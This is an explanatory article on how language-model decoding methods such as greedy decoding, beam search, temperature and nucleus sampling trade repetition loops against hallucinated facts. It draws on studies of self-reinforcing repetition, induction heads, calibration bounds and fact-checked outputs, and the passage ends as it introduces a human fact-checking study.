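# Random sampling in language models: less repetition, harder-to-detect hallucination

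## How a language model chooses its next word, and the claimed trade-off

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible word is to come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. A separate procedure, called the decoding method, uses the model's estimates to choose each word. The simplest method always chooses the most probable word. Most others choose at random, with more probable words chosen more often.

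Choosing the most likely words tends to produce text that gets stuck repeating the same phrase or sentence. Random sampling prevents most of this repetition, but some researchers argue that it replaces it with fluent false statements, and that readers are far more likely to miss these than repeated text.

### Tokens and probabilities

Language models work with tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens that a model can write, at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. To continue a text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores, or logits, can be any number, positive or negative. A formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that all lie above zero and add up to 1:

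pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the developer or user sets. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities. The decoding method picks a token, the program appends it to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again for the longer text. This repeats until the method picks an end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit. Because every later choice depends on the text so far, an odd token early on can affect everything that follows.

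The probabilities describe text and carry no separate information about truth. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the text it learned from, without checking them against the world. As Aboulalaâ puts it, a high probability means that a continuation is typical, not that it is correct.

### Decoding methods

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt should always give the same text. A temperature setting of 0 means greedy decoding, because the softmax gives all the probability to the top token as T approaches 0. Greedy decoding looks only one token ahead, so it can miss a text that is more probable as a whole. Suppose the most probable first word has probability 0.5 and its most probable next word has probability 0.4, which gives the pair a probability of 0.20. The second most probable first word has probability 0.3 and a next word with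 probability 0.9, which gives that pair 0.27. Greedy decoding still takes the first pair, because it picks the first word before considering the second.

Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial texts at once. At each step it extends all of them by one token and keeps the few with the highest overall probability, and at the end it returns the best one. With room for two partial texts, it would find the 0.27 pair. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) judge beam search a good fit for translation and summarisation, where output length is fairly predictable, and a poorer one for dialogue and stories. According to Aboulalaâ, conversational systems had largely abandoned it by 2026.

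Random sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length 1, cut into one piece per token, with each piece as long as that token's probability. The token whose piece the dart hits is written next. Unrestricted sampling uses the probabilities exactly as the model computed them. Its weakness is that the thousands of very short pieces add up. If the implausible tokens together hold 3 percent of the line, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one of them. Developers therefore usually adjust the probabilities before the draw, and there are three common ways to do this.

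A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely, while a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Temperature never removes a token, so even a nonsensical one keeps some chance of being selected.

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. The number k stays fixed, while the model's certainty varies from one position to the next. In one of Aboulalaâ's examples, "The capital of France is", a single token should get nearly all the probability, so a k of 40 also keeps 39 poor candidates. After "The story begins with", the same k may exclude many good ones.

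*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling. This method keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p, often 0.9 or 0.95, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. The set shrinks to one or two tokens when the probability is concentrated on them, and can grow to a thousand when many continuations are plausible.

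To see what each setting does, suppose a text reads "The dog ran after the" and the model can choose from only three next words: "cat" with probability 0.5, "ball" with 0.3 and "car" with 0.2.

| Token | Greedy (T = 0) | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.8, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.625 |
| ball | 0 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.375 |
| car | 0 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0 |

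The temperature columns come from raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.5, the probabilities are squared to give 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which sum to 0.38, so "cat" gets 0.25/0.38, or about 0.66. The column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding. At T = 2, the calculation uses square roots instead. In the nucleus column, "cat" alone falls short of 0.8, but "cat" and "ball" together reach it exactly, so "car" drops out and the other two probabilities are divided by 0.8.

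Even at T = 0.5, sampling picks a word other than "cat" about one time in three. Low-temperature sampling is therefore much more random than greedy decoding, at least when the model's prediction is as uncertain as it is here.

Systems often combine these settings, and the order matters. By convention, temperature comes first, then top-k, then top-p, so a high temperature weakens the protection that nucleus sampling gives. At T = 2, "cat" and "ball" together have a probability of only 0.74, so a nucleus with p = 0.8 includes "car" again.

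### Loops, degenerate text and hallucinations

A loop is text in which the model keeps repeating the same words or the same sentence. Degenerate text is a broader category that covers any text that follows a repetitive pattern or keeps rephrasing itself, with verbatim loops as the extreme form. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a list of web addresses that differ only in their last letters, so the list follows a pattern even though no address repeats.

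A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the given source does not support. The definition covers both cases because researchers have used the word in both senses. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers on summarisation then used it for anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. As general-purpose models spread, it came to mean factual error about the world.

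The two senses of hallucination can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine giving a model a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, then asking where he lives. If the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no address, its answer is true of the world but contradicts the passage. They propose specifying a reference for every test, whether a document, a database or the facts of the world, and counting an output as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to that reference.

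Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) would reserve the term "hallucination" for confident errors, because these give the reader no cue to check them, and would exclude answers in which the model expresses doubt. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, they audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35 percent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Restricting the term matters for any claim about detection, because "I am not sure, but perhaps 1912" and a flat "1912" may be equally wrong, but only the first warns the reader.

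Some papers count repetition itself as hallucination. In machine translation, *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) has a category of "oscillatory hallucinations", translations that erroneously repeat words and phrases, and the *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) describes the same type as a repeating sequence of words. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) calls the loops of the speech recognition model Whisper "repetition hallucinations". In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026) extend this usage to chatbots. They write that high temperatures raise the risk of unfactual text, while beam search can produce repetitive output, which they call another form of hallucination.

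Counting repetition as hallucination makes sense for translation and transcription, where a phrase repeated only in the output is unfaithful to the source. When comparing decoding methods, however, loops and hallucinations need separate counts. A model that prints one true sentence fifty times has made no false claim, and it has not hallucinated by the definition of Liu and colleagues. If loops counted as hallucinations, switching from greedy decoding to sampling could also lower one kind of hallucination and raise another, and a single rate would not show either change.

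### The argument for nucleus sampling

Holtzman and colleagues made the best-known case against choosing the most likely text. They had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of documents. This 2019 OpenAI model has 762 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. One opening was a mock news item about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search began a sentence about the study's authors and then repeated the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico again and again. Unrestricted sampling avoided the loop but produced incoherent text about "Bolivian Cavalleros" that included the line of dialogue "Lunch, marge."

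A second opening reported that young whales had stranded on the coast of Western Australia. Beam search kept repeating that the number of stranded whales had risen by more than 50 per cent. Unrestricted sampling produced the name of a nonexistent animal, the "umidauda". Top-k sampling jumped to the closure of a pumping station and a list of killer-whale catastrophes. When the researchers combined a smaller k with a temperature of 0.7, a common pairing at the time, the text repeated itself again. The nucleus sample stayed closest to the subject, although it drifted from whales to petrels and seemed to mix up the two.

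A few examples like these prove little, so Holtzman and colleagues also generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase, at least two tokens long, three or more times in a row. They also measured perplexity, which reflects how hard a text's tokens are for the model to predict on average. A perplexity of 12 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

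| Source of the text | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Top-k, k = 40, T = 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.28% | 13.82 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

Nearly three quarters of the greedy passages ended in a loop. Beam search seems less repetitive than it is, because wider beams produce shorter texts with less room for repetition. Human text is much less predictable than the output of greedy decoding or beam search, but more predictable than that of unrestricted sampling. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the unpredictability of unrestricted sampling to the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of improbable tokens that together receive more probability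 than they should. Nucleus sampling cuts off this tail, and its output is closest to human text in perplexity. It also scored highest on a measure that combines human ratings of how typical a passage seems with the probability the model assigns to it, with 0.97 against 0.67 for unrestricted sampling.

The advantage over top-k sampling is smaller than the examples suggest. With k = 640, top-k matched the human loop rate exactly and scored 0.94 on the combined measure. Holtzman and colleagues reply that k is rarely set above 100 in practice and that high values make the text less coherent. For this model, there is little doubt about the advantage over greedy decoding, since the loop rate falls from 74 percent to under 1 percent.

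None of these measures tests whether a passage is true, though truth hardly matters when the passage continues a story about talking unicorns. The sampling faults in the examples do not resemble subtle misinformation either, because a reader who sees "Lunch, marge." knows at once that something has gone wrong. Nucleus sampling removes much of this visible nonsense by cutting off the tail of unlikely words, but it does nothing to make the remaining fluent text accurate.

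### The claim and its three parts

Five years later, Ivgi and colleagues claimed that random sampling reduces repetition but increases hallucinations, which are harder to detect than repetition and may do users more harm. They explain this by treating loops, degenerate text and hallucinations as alternative "fallback behaviors" of a model that lacks the knowledge a request requires, so a decoding method that suppresses one leads to another.

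Their evidence comes from models that had to list more facts than they knew. The claim itself contains three statements, and each needs its own kind of test:

1. Sampling reduces loops.
2. Sampling increases hallucinations.
3. The new errors are harder to detect than the loops they replace.

Counting loops in the same model's output under different decoding methods is enough to test the first statement, and the GPT-2 figures already support it for one early base model (a model trained only to predict text). Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, still get stuck in loops. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, a higher temperature reduces this looping without removing its cause.

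The second statement is ambiguous because "more hallucinations" can mean a larger number of false claims or a larger share of them. Suppose greedy decoding yields ten sentences: one true, one false, and eight repetitions of these two. Sampling yields ten different sentences, five true and five false. The number of distinct false claims has risen from one to five, but their share of all distinct claims is one half in both cases. Two studies of the same outputs could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one reports only the number and the other only the share. The effect also depends on the sampling settings, which range from a low temperature such as T = 0.3 with a narrow nucleus to unrestricted draws at T = 1 and above.

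The third statement compares how easily a human reader or a piece of software notices two kinds of fault. Ivgi and colleagues counted repetitions and hallucinations, but the body of their paper supports the difference in detectability only with reasoning, not with a test on readers. The reasoning is plausible, because a reader can see repetition on the page but needs outside knowledge to catch a wrong date in a well-formed sentence. Kim and colleagues call confident errors the more dangerous kind for the same reason. However, the reasoning does not cover every error that sampling introduces. Random sampling also produced "umidauda", which a reader can find suspicious without looking it up.

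## Why the likeliest words form loops and random draws invent facts

Loops and invented facts can both result from how a model spreads probability when it lacks a good continuation. Repeating earlier text is a single option that can hold a fair amount of probability, while the probability of saying something new is split among many possible claims. Greedy decoding picks the most likely option, which in this case is the repetition. Random sampling often picks one of the new claims, most of which are false.

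### How a loop feeds itself

A language model usually assigns a sentence a higher probability once that sentence has appeared in the text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this effect with a 750-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia articles. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times and recorded the probability the model gave each token in every copy. For example, they could compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They tested 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

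One earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 percent of the tokens, even in the random strings. Further copies kept raising the average probability until it levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. It was stronger for sentences that were already probable before any repetition, which greedy decoding tends to produce. In the human-written Wikipedia collection, by contrast, only about 0.02 percent of sentences immediately repeat the one before.

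Greedy decoding stays in a loop as long as the next token of the repeated sentence is more probable than every alternative, even if its probability is only 0.4. Each new copy tends to make the repeated tokens more probable. Random sampling can leave the loop at any token. If every token of a 20-token sentence has a 0.9 probability of continuing the loop, the chance that sampling copies the whole sentence is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. If self-reinforcement raises the probability per token to 0.99, the chance rises to 82 percent, and at 0.999 it reaches 98 percent. Sampling therefore breaks loops most easily near their start. Xu and colleagues suggest that it may also prevent some loops from starting, because sampled sentences are less probable to begin with and so reinforce themselves less.

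An experiment with Pythia, a family of base models, fits this arithmetic. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) cut off 16,000 sentences after 50 characters and had a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model continue them with greedy decoding. The model repeated itself in 82 percent of cases. Nucleus sampling was much less effective at stopping the repetition when the prompt already contained several copies of the repeated passage. With p below 0.5, nearly all outputs still contained a repetition, though often of a different passage. A single repetition was enough to mark an output as repetitive, so this measure makes sampling look worse than a count of endless loops would.

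Mahaut and Franzon also found that identical loops can arise in different ways. When a loop followed ordinary text, the model gave the repeated passage a high probability from the start. When they showed the model the same passage twice, the passage's probability began low and rose sharply after the second copy. The model also used partly different components in the two cases.

### What does the copying

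Attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier positions in the text, partly explain the loops. Some of them, called induction heads, continue a sequence that has occurred before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of A B C A B, after which the model should predict C. A head in an earlier layer first copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also carries information about B. At the second B, the induction head uses that information to locate C and raises its probability. These two kinds of heads are enough to produce the behaviour in a small two-layer model, but larger models use more complicated mechanisms.

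This kind of copying is useful when a person's name recurs throughout an article. It can also sustain a loop, because once a sentence starts to repeat, the same lookup finds the next word of the earlier copy at every step.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) tested whether induction heads cause loops. The researchers collected 100 repetitive texts that models had written with greedy decoding, then switched off attention heads at the point where the repetition began. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, switching off the 3 percent with the strongest induction behaviour sharply reduced repetition. However, repetition increased again when they switched off more heads, and switching off randomly chosen heads also reduced repetition somewhat. Induction heads therefore contribute to loops, but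 the experiment does not show that they are the only cause.

In tests where the model had to recognise letter patterns from ten examples, switching off three or more induction heads also lowered the share it recognised by about 75 percentage points. Doan and colleagues had more success with "repetition neurons", individual units that become more active once a text starts repeating. Switching off those in the middle layers reduced repetition with little damage to pattern recognition.

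The link between these neurons and induction heads is uncertain. In *Repetition Neurons* (2024), Hiraoka and Inui found that the two partly occurred in the same layers of Gemma-2B, but found no strong match in Pythia or LLaMA. In *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Yin and colleagues went further, claiming that induction heads drive loops by outweighing the other heads. Shuxun Wang, the first author, withdrew the paper in December 2025, so it should not count as evidence.

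Researchers also disagree about how much of the problem comes from the training text. Li and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 models on texts sorted by repetitiveness and found that more repetitive training text led to more repetitive output. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared models that were already trained. The test started each model from random pairs of tokens and repeatedly added its most probable next token, showing it only the last two tokens each time. A small Pythia model ended up repeating a single token from 43 percent of the starting pairs, compared with 5 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size trained on the same text, so something besides the training text must matter in this test. But a two-token window is far from normal use, and Vera Zúñiga acknowledges that such a comparison cannot refute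 an experiment that changed the training text.

### Why repetition can be the safest guess

Self-reinforcement explains why loops persist, but not why a model starts repeating itself. Pipis, Garg and colleagues offer an explanation in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (December 2025, later revised). They consider a point in a text where the writer can either make progress, such as by writing the next step of a proof, or do something easy, such as restating a known fact. The right way to make progress depends on the situation, while the easy action is the same everywhere.

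Their Proposition 3.1 assumes n equally common situations. In situation i, the training text takes the correct "hard" action aᵢ with probability 1 − p and the easy action a₀ with probability p. The learner cannot tell the situations apart, so it must use the same probabilities in all of them: q₀ for the easy action and q₁ to qₙ for the hard ones. Training minimises the average loss, which penalises the learner for giving low probability to what the text actually does:

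loss = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

A sum of this form is smallest when each q equals the weight in front of its logarithm, provided that the weights add up to 1. Here they do, since p + n × (1 − p)/n = 1. The best solution therefore gives the easy action probability q₀ = p and splits the remaining 1 − p equally among the n hard actions, so each gets (1 − p)/n.

A learner that can't tell n hard actions apart gives the easy action probability p and splits the remaining 1 − p evenly among the hard ones. Greedy decoding therefore takes the easy action whenever p is larger than (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3, three hard actions are enough, because each gets only 0.7/3, or about 0.23. Someone who knew which hard action was correct would take it 70 percent of the time, yet the learner's most probable action is the easy one. If the easy action leads back to the same decision, greedy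 decoding takes it again and a loop begins.

The same reasoning applies to whole phrases, because a phrase's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. It is extreme to assume that a model cannot tell the options apart at all, but Pipis and colleagues expect a milder version of the effect whenever a model can only partly tell them apart.

They tested the idea by training a small model, with about 85 million parameters, to find its way through a maze-like graph. The path from the start led to a junction with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. At each step, the example routes moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. A perfect learner using greedy decoding would go straight to the goal. The trained model often went back and forth between the start and the junction instead, and reached the goal only 5.5 percent of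 the time. Choosing a branch at random would have succeeded 20 percent of the time.

Random sampling greatly reduced the looping, but accuracy rose only to about 20 percent. The model still could not identify the right branch, so it guessed one instead of failing to choose.

In another version of the task, some example routes took a wrong branch, reached a dead end and started again. At T = 1, a model trained on these routes reached the goal 72 percent of the time. It needed 67 steps on average, against 25 for a perfect learner. Sampling was much more useful in this version because the model could detect a dead end and try again. A made-up date in a biography gives no such signal, so the text continues from it.

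Pipis and colleagues compared OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with QwQ-32B, the larger model whose texts it learned from. They stopped the small model just before it became stuck on a mathematics problem, then sampled 50 continuations from each model at T = 0.7. GPT-5 checked whether each continuation contained any of the insights needed to solve the problem. It found that 34 of the larger model's continuations did, but only 1 of the smaller model's. The small model gave very little probability to useful next steps, as the proposition would predict, although we can't tell from a single problem how often this happens.

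### Loops from small, persistent errors

A model can also loop when every option is easy to learn. In another version of the graph task, the example routes took one of the five branches at random each time they reached the junction. A wrong branch led to a dead end and back to the start. The correct probability of each branch was therefore 0.2, but the trained model's values were slightly off, such as 0.22 or 0.18.

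Such small differences mattered because they tended to persist from one visit to the next, and greedy decoding turned a slight preference into the same choice again and again. On average, the model entered its most-visited branch almost 12 times per attempt, and it reached the goal in 44 percent of cases.

On consecutive visits to the junction, the model's top choice stayed the same 80 percent of the time, and its second choice 60 percent of the time. The model was probably not just copying its earlier choice, because greedy decoding never takes the second choice. Pipis and colleagues conclude that the errors themselves are correlated over time.

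Sampling solved this problem almost completely, raising accuracy to about 99 percent. At T = 1, the routes were as short as those of a perfect learner. Random sampling can therefore remove a loop with little harm when the model has learned nearly the right probabilities, but when it hasn't learned enough to favor the right choice, the sampled output is only a guess.

Pipis and colleagues also showed that a small amount of repetitive training text can make loops reinforce themselves. In the task with the hard junction, they replaced 0.1 percent of the training examples with endless loops between the start and the junction. The model behaved much as before early in an attempt, but after it had gone back and forth several times, the probability of returning to the start climbed towards 1. Without the loop examples, this probability did not build up.

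### What happens when a fact is missing

The proposition also helps explain factual errors, although Pipis and colleagues do not apply it to them. As an invented example, suppose a model is listing a committee's members and does not know the next name. It gives a probability of 0.2 to repeating the previous name and splits the remaining 0.8 equally among 20 plausible new names, so each gets 0.04. Only one of the new names is correct.

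| Decoding method | Repeats a name | Gives the correct name | Gives a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 56% | 2% | 42% |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 20% | 4% | 76% |

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.2 to repeating a name and 0.04 to each of 20 new names, 19 of which are wrong. Greedy decoding always repeats the name because it picks the most likely option. Sampling at temperature 1 produces one of the wrong new names 76 percent of the time (19 × 0.04). A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, which gives repetition a weight of 0.04 and each new name 0.0016. These weights sum to 0.072, so the chance of repeating is 0.04/0.072, or about 56 percent.

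A new name is correct 5 percent of the time at either temperature, because all 20 names remain equally likely. Temperature only changes how often the model produces a new name. In this example, sampling produces more false claims than greedy decoding. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 would not help much, because it keeps the repetition and 18 of the 20 names, and it may discard the correct one.

Sampling can produce a wrong answer even when the model gives the correct one the highest probability. Suppose the model gives the correct year of an event a probability of 0.51. Greedy decoding always picks that year, but sampling at a temperature of T = 1 picks a wrong one 49 percent of the time. Lowering the temperature helps more when the other 0.49 is spread over many years. With seven wrong years at 0.07 each, T = 0.5 raises the chance of a correct answer to 88 percent. With a single wrong year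 at 0.49, it raises the chance only to 52 percent.

Here sampling causes errors on a fact that the model could have stated correctly. Sampling can also avoid errors that greedy decoding makes. If the wrong year has a probability of 0.51 and the correct year 0.49, greedy decoding is wrong every time, while sampling is right almost half the time.

Which case is more common depends on calibration, or whether the model's probabilities match how often its answers are correct. Suppose a model chooses between two answers on each of many questions, and the answers it gives a probability of 0.6 are right 60 percent of the time, while those it gives 0.4 are right 40 percent of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the more probable answer, so it is right 60 percent of the time. Sampling picks that answer only 60 percent of the time and the other one 40 percent of the time, so it is right in 0.6² +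 0.4², or 52 percent, of cases.

If a calibrated model assigns the possible answers probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, a sampled answer is right with probability q₁² + q₂² + …, which is at most the largest q. Greedy decoding picks the most likely answer, so it is right with probability equal to the largest q. For single answers, it is therefore at least as accurate as sampling. The two are equally accurate when all the possible answers are equally likely.

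### Greedy decoding also hallucinates

Greedy decoding avoids false names in the committee example only because repetition is the most probable option. If repetition had a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.2, the 20 names would get almost 0.05 each. Greedy decoding would then write whichever name was slightly more probable than the others, and that name would probably be wrong. It would also give the same name every time someone asked the question.

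Models also invent facts under greedy decoding, which makes no random draws. Ivgi and colleagues used it in most of their experiments, including one in which models had to list the works of invented people. Smaller Pythia models more often repeated items, while larger ones more often made up new ones. Random draws cannot explain those hallucinations. As models improve, they seem less likely to repeat themselves when they lack knowledge, so the most probable continuation is more often a false statement.

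Besides repeating itself, a model can take the easy option of answering "I don't know", which fits almost any question it cannot answer. If this reply has a probability of 0.2 and 20 names share the rest equally, greedy decoding always produces it, while sampling at T = 1 produces a name 80 percent of the time. If its probability is only 0.03, greedy decoding never produces it, while sampling occasionally does. Whether random sampling increases hallucinations therefore depends on which response training has made most likely.

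### How small risks add up

A small chance of error at each token adds up over a long answer. Suppose an answer contains 20 fact-bearing tokens, such as the deciding parts of names, dates or numbers, and the correct token has a probability of 0.98 each time. Greedy decoding gets all 20 right. Sampling at T = 1 has a 2 percent chance of error at each one, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. With 100 such tokens, it is 87 percent. Reducing the risk per token to 0.5 percent lowers the chance for 20 tokens to about 10 percent.

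This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. If they tend to occur together, fewer answers contain an error, but those answers contain more errors each. A wrong token can also cause later mistakes. After a wrong birthplace, for example, the model may be more likely to name a school in the wrong city.

The calculation also covers only facts for which the correct token is the most probable. When a wrong token is the most probable, greedy decoding produces an error too. Some words in an answer also matter more than others. Choosing "large" instead of "big" usually changes nothing, but choosing 1921 instead of 1912 makes the sentence false. Some newer decoding methods therefore reduce randomness only at certain points in a sentence.

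### Formal results on calibration and hallucination

Several mathematical results identify conditions under which a language model must produce false statements, even if all its training text is true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. One example is what a particular person had for lunch on a particular day.

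Their argument starts with the facts that appear exactly once in the training text. A classic statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, uses them to estimate the probability that the next fact will be new. If 200 of 1,000 observed facts appear only once, about 20 percent of future facts should be ones that have not appeared before. A calibrated model must therefore give roughly this much probability to statements it has never seen. It cannot tell which of these are true, and plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones, so most of this probability goes to false statements. In simplified form:

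hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small correction terms

The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such fact and that the training data do not indicate which unseen statements are true. The correction terms are small when the training text is large and false statements far outnumber true ones. The bound does not apply to facts that appear many times or follow from rules, such as arithmetic results.

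Calibration here compares the probabilities with which the model generates statements with how often those statements occur in the world's text, not with the model's confidence in an answer. The result therefore applies to unrestricted sampling at T = 1. Greedy decoding and lower temperatures change these probabilities, which weakens or removes the guarantee. For example, a model that only repeats one true sentence is badly calibrated, so the bound does not apply to it.

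*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". It shows that generating valid answers is at least as hard as recognising them. Any model that generates answers can also judge them, by accepting those to which it gives enough probability. Its error rate as a generator is at least about twice its error rate when judging an equal mix of valid answers and random errors, again minus correction terms for calibration and for the number of possible errors. Anything that makes true and false statements hard to distinguish can therefore cause hallucinations, including a model that is too simple for the task.

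A bound similar to the earlier one applies to arbitrary facts. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthday questions wrong. Greedy decoding breaks the calibration this bound depends on, but it doesn't make the answers true. If an unknown birthday is equally likely to be any of 365 days, greedy decoding and sampling are both wrong 364 times out of 365. The model can avoid the error only by giving a different kind of answer, such as "I don't know".

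Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that common tests discourage models from admitting ignorance. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can only help. The researchers propose deducting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. With a three-point penalty, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75 percent. This would change what developers train models to do, whereas a decoding method can only choose among responses that training has made likely.

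Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) examine a different trade-off in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. They treat a language as a set of valid texts. A model sees random examples from one of many candidate languages, without being told which, and must generate new valid texts. They ask whether the model can eventually avoid all invalid texts, which they count as hallucinations, and still be able to produce every valid one, which they call breadth. They call a lack of breadth mode collapse.

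"On the Limits of Language Generation" (2024) proves that for most collections of candidate languages, a large class of models, including those that predict the next token, cannot both avoid invalid texts and produce all the valid ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had shown earlier that year that a generator can always learn to avoid invalid texts if it may leave out some valid ones, provided that the candidate languages can be listed one after another. This suggests why restricting a model's output can help. Unrestricted sampling can produce any text, whereas top-k and nucleus sampling rule out many texts and greedy decoding leaves only one per prompt. But a narrower range is not necessarily more accurate, since the one text that greedy decoding leaves may be false.

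The result holds as the number of training examples grows without limit, and it gives no hallucination rate for any actual model. It also assumes that the model sees only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that the conflict disappears for any listable collection of languages if the model also sees examples marked as invalid. Training on human feedback can provide some of this information by marking false answers as wrong, but no decoding method can provide it by itself.

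## Fact-checking the same model under different decoding methods

Researchers can test how a decoding method affects accuracy by giving one model the same openings, changing only the decoding method, and checking the resulting sentences against a reference. Two groups did this with base models, in 2019 and 2022. In both experiments, random sampling greatly reduced repetition but also lowered the share of statements scored as correct by software. The size of that drop depended on the sampling settings and on whether software or people checked the statements.

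### Continuing Wikipedia openings

Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues (2019) trained several models for *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text*. Their main results come from the largest, which has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on about 16 billion words of news. They prompted it with the title and first sentence of each of the 1,000 most visited Wikipedia pages of 2017, had it generate 256 more tokens, and kept the first five sentences. For decoding methods that sample randomly, they repeated this three times and averaged the results.

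An automatic fact-checker then compared each sentence with Wikipedia. It retrieved relevant pages, selected sentences from them, and classified the claim as supported, refuted or not settled by that evidence. Because the checker processed one sentence at a time, the researchers first replaced pronouns with the names they referred to.

They measured repetition by counting distinct 4-grams, which are different runs of four tokens. They measured accuracy as the share of sentences the checker supported, both out of all sentences and out of "verified" sentences, those it either supported or refuted. For example, if the checker supports two of five sentences, refutes one and leaves two open, supported sentences make up 40 percent of the total and 67 percent of the verified ones.

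| Source of the text | Distinct 4-grams | Supported, share of all sentences | Supported, share of verified sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia itself | 222.5 | 36.6% | 93.0% |
| Top-k | 143.5 | 13.0% | 70.2% |
| Nucleus | 136.7 | 13.9% | 70.8% |
| Greedy decoding | 67.4 | 19.6% | 78.7% |
| Beam search | 59.5 | 25.5% | 84.5% |

Greedy decoding and beam search produced at most about half as many distinct 4-grams as the sampling methods, but their verified sentences were true more often, by about 8 percentage points for greedy decoding and 14 for beam search. Massarelli and colleagues suggest that random choices do the most harm at certain positions, such as inside a name.

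### Counting each fact once

A model can raise its score by repeating a true sentence. If it writes the same one five times, the checker marks 100 percent of its sentences as supported, although the reader learns only one fact. Massarelli and colleagues therefore calculated a second set of scores that counts each fact once. They treated two sentences as the same fact if the checker gave them the same verdict on the same evidence. The repetitive text then scores 20 percent, because only one of its five sentences counts.

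This correction removed nearly all the difference between the methods in the number of true statements. The share of all sentences that were supported fell from 25.5 to 11.9 percent for beam search, from 19.6 to 12.1 percent for greedy decoding, from 13.9 to 11.4 percent for nucleus sampling, and from 13.0 to 11.1 percent for top-k. Each method therefore produced an average of between 0.55 and 0.60 distinct supported facts per five-sentence text.

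The share of verified sentences that were supported changed much less. With each fact counted once, it was 81.6 percent for beam search, 77.2 percent for greedy decoding, 69.4 percent for top-k and 68.9 percent for nucleus sampling. According to the automatic checker, the sampled texts contained about as many different true statements as the others, but more false ones.

The training text also mattered. A small model trained on Wikipedia produced few distinct supported facts under any decoding method, even though the openings came from Wikipedia. It tended to write endless lists of names, like those on Wikipedia's list pages, and the checker could not verify them.

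### The human check

Massarelli and colleagues also had people fact-check the continuations of 200 openings, with five judgements for each sentence. This check covered top-k, greedy decoding and beam search, but not nucleus sampling.

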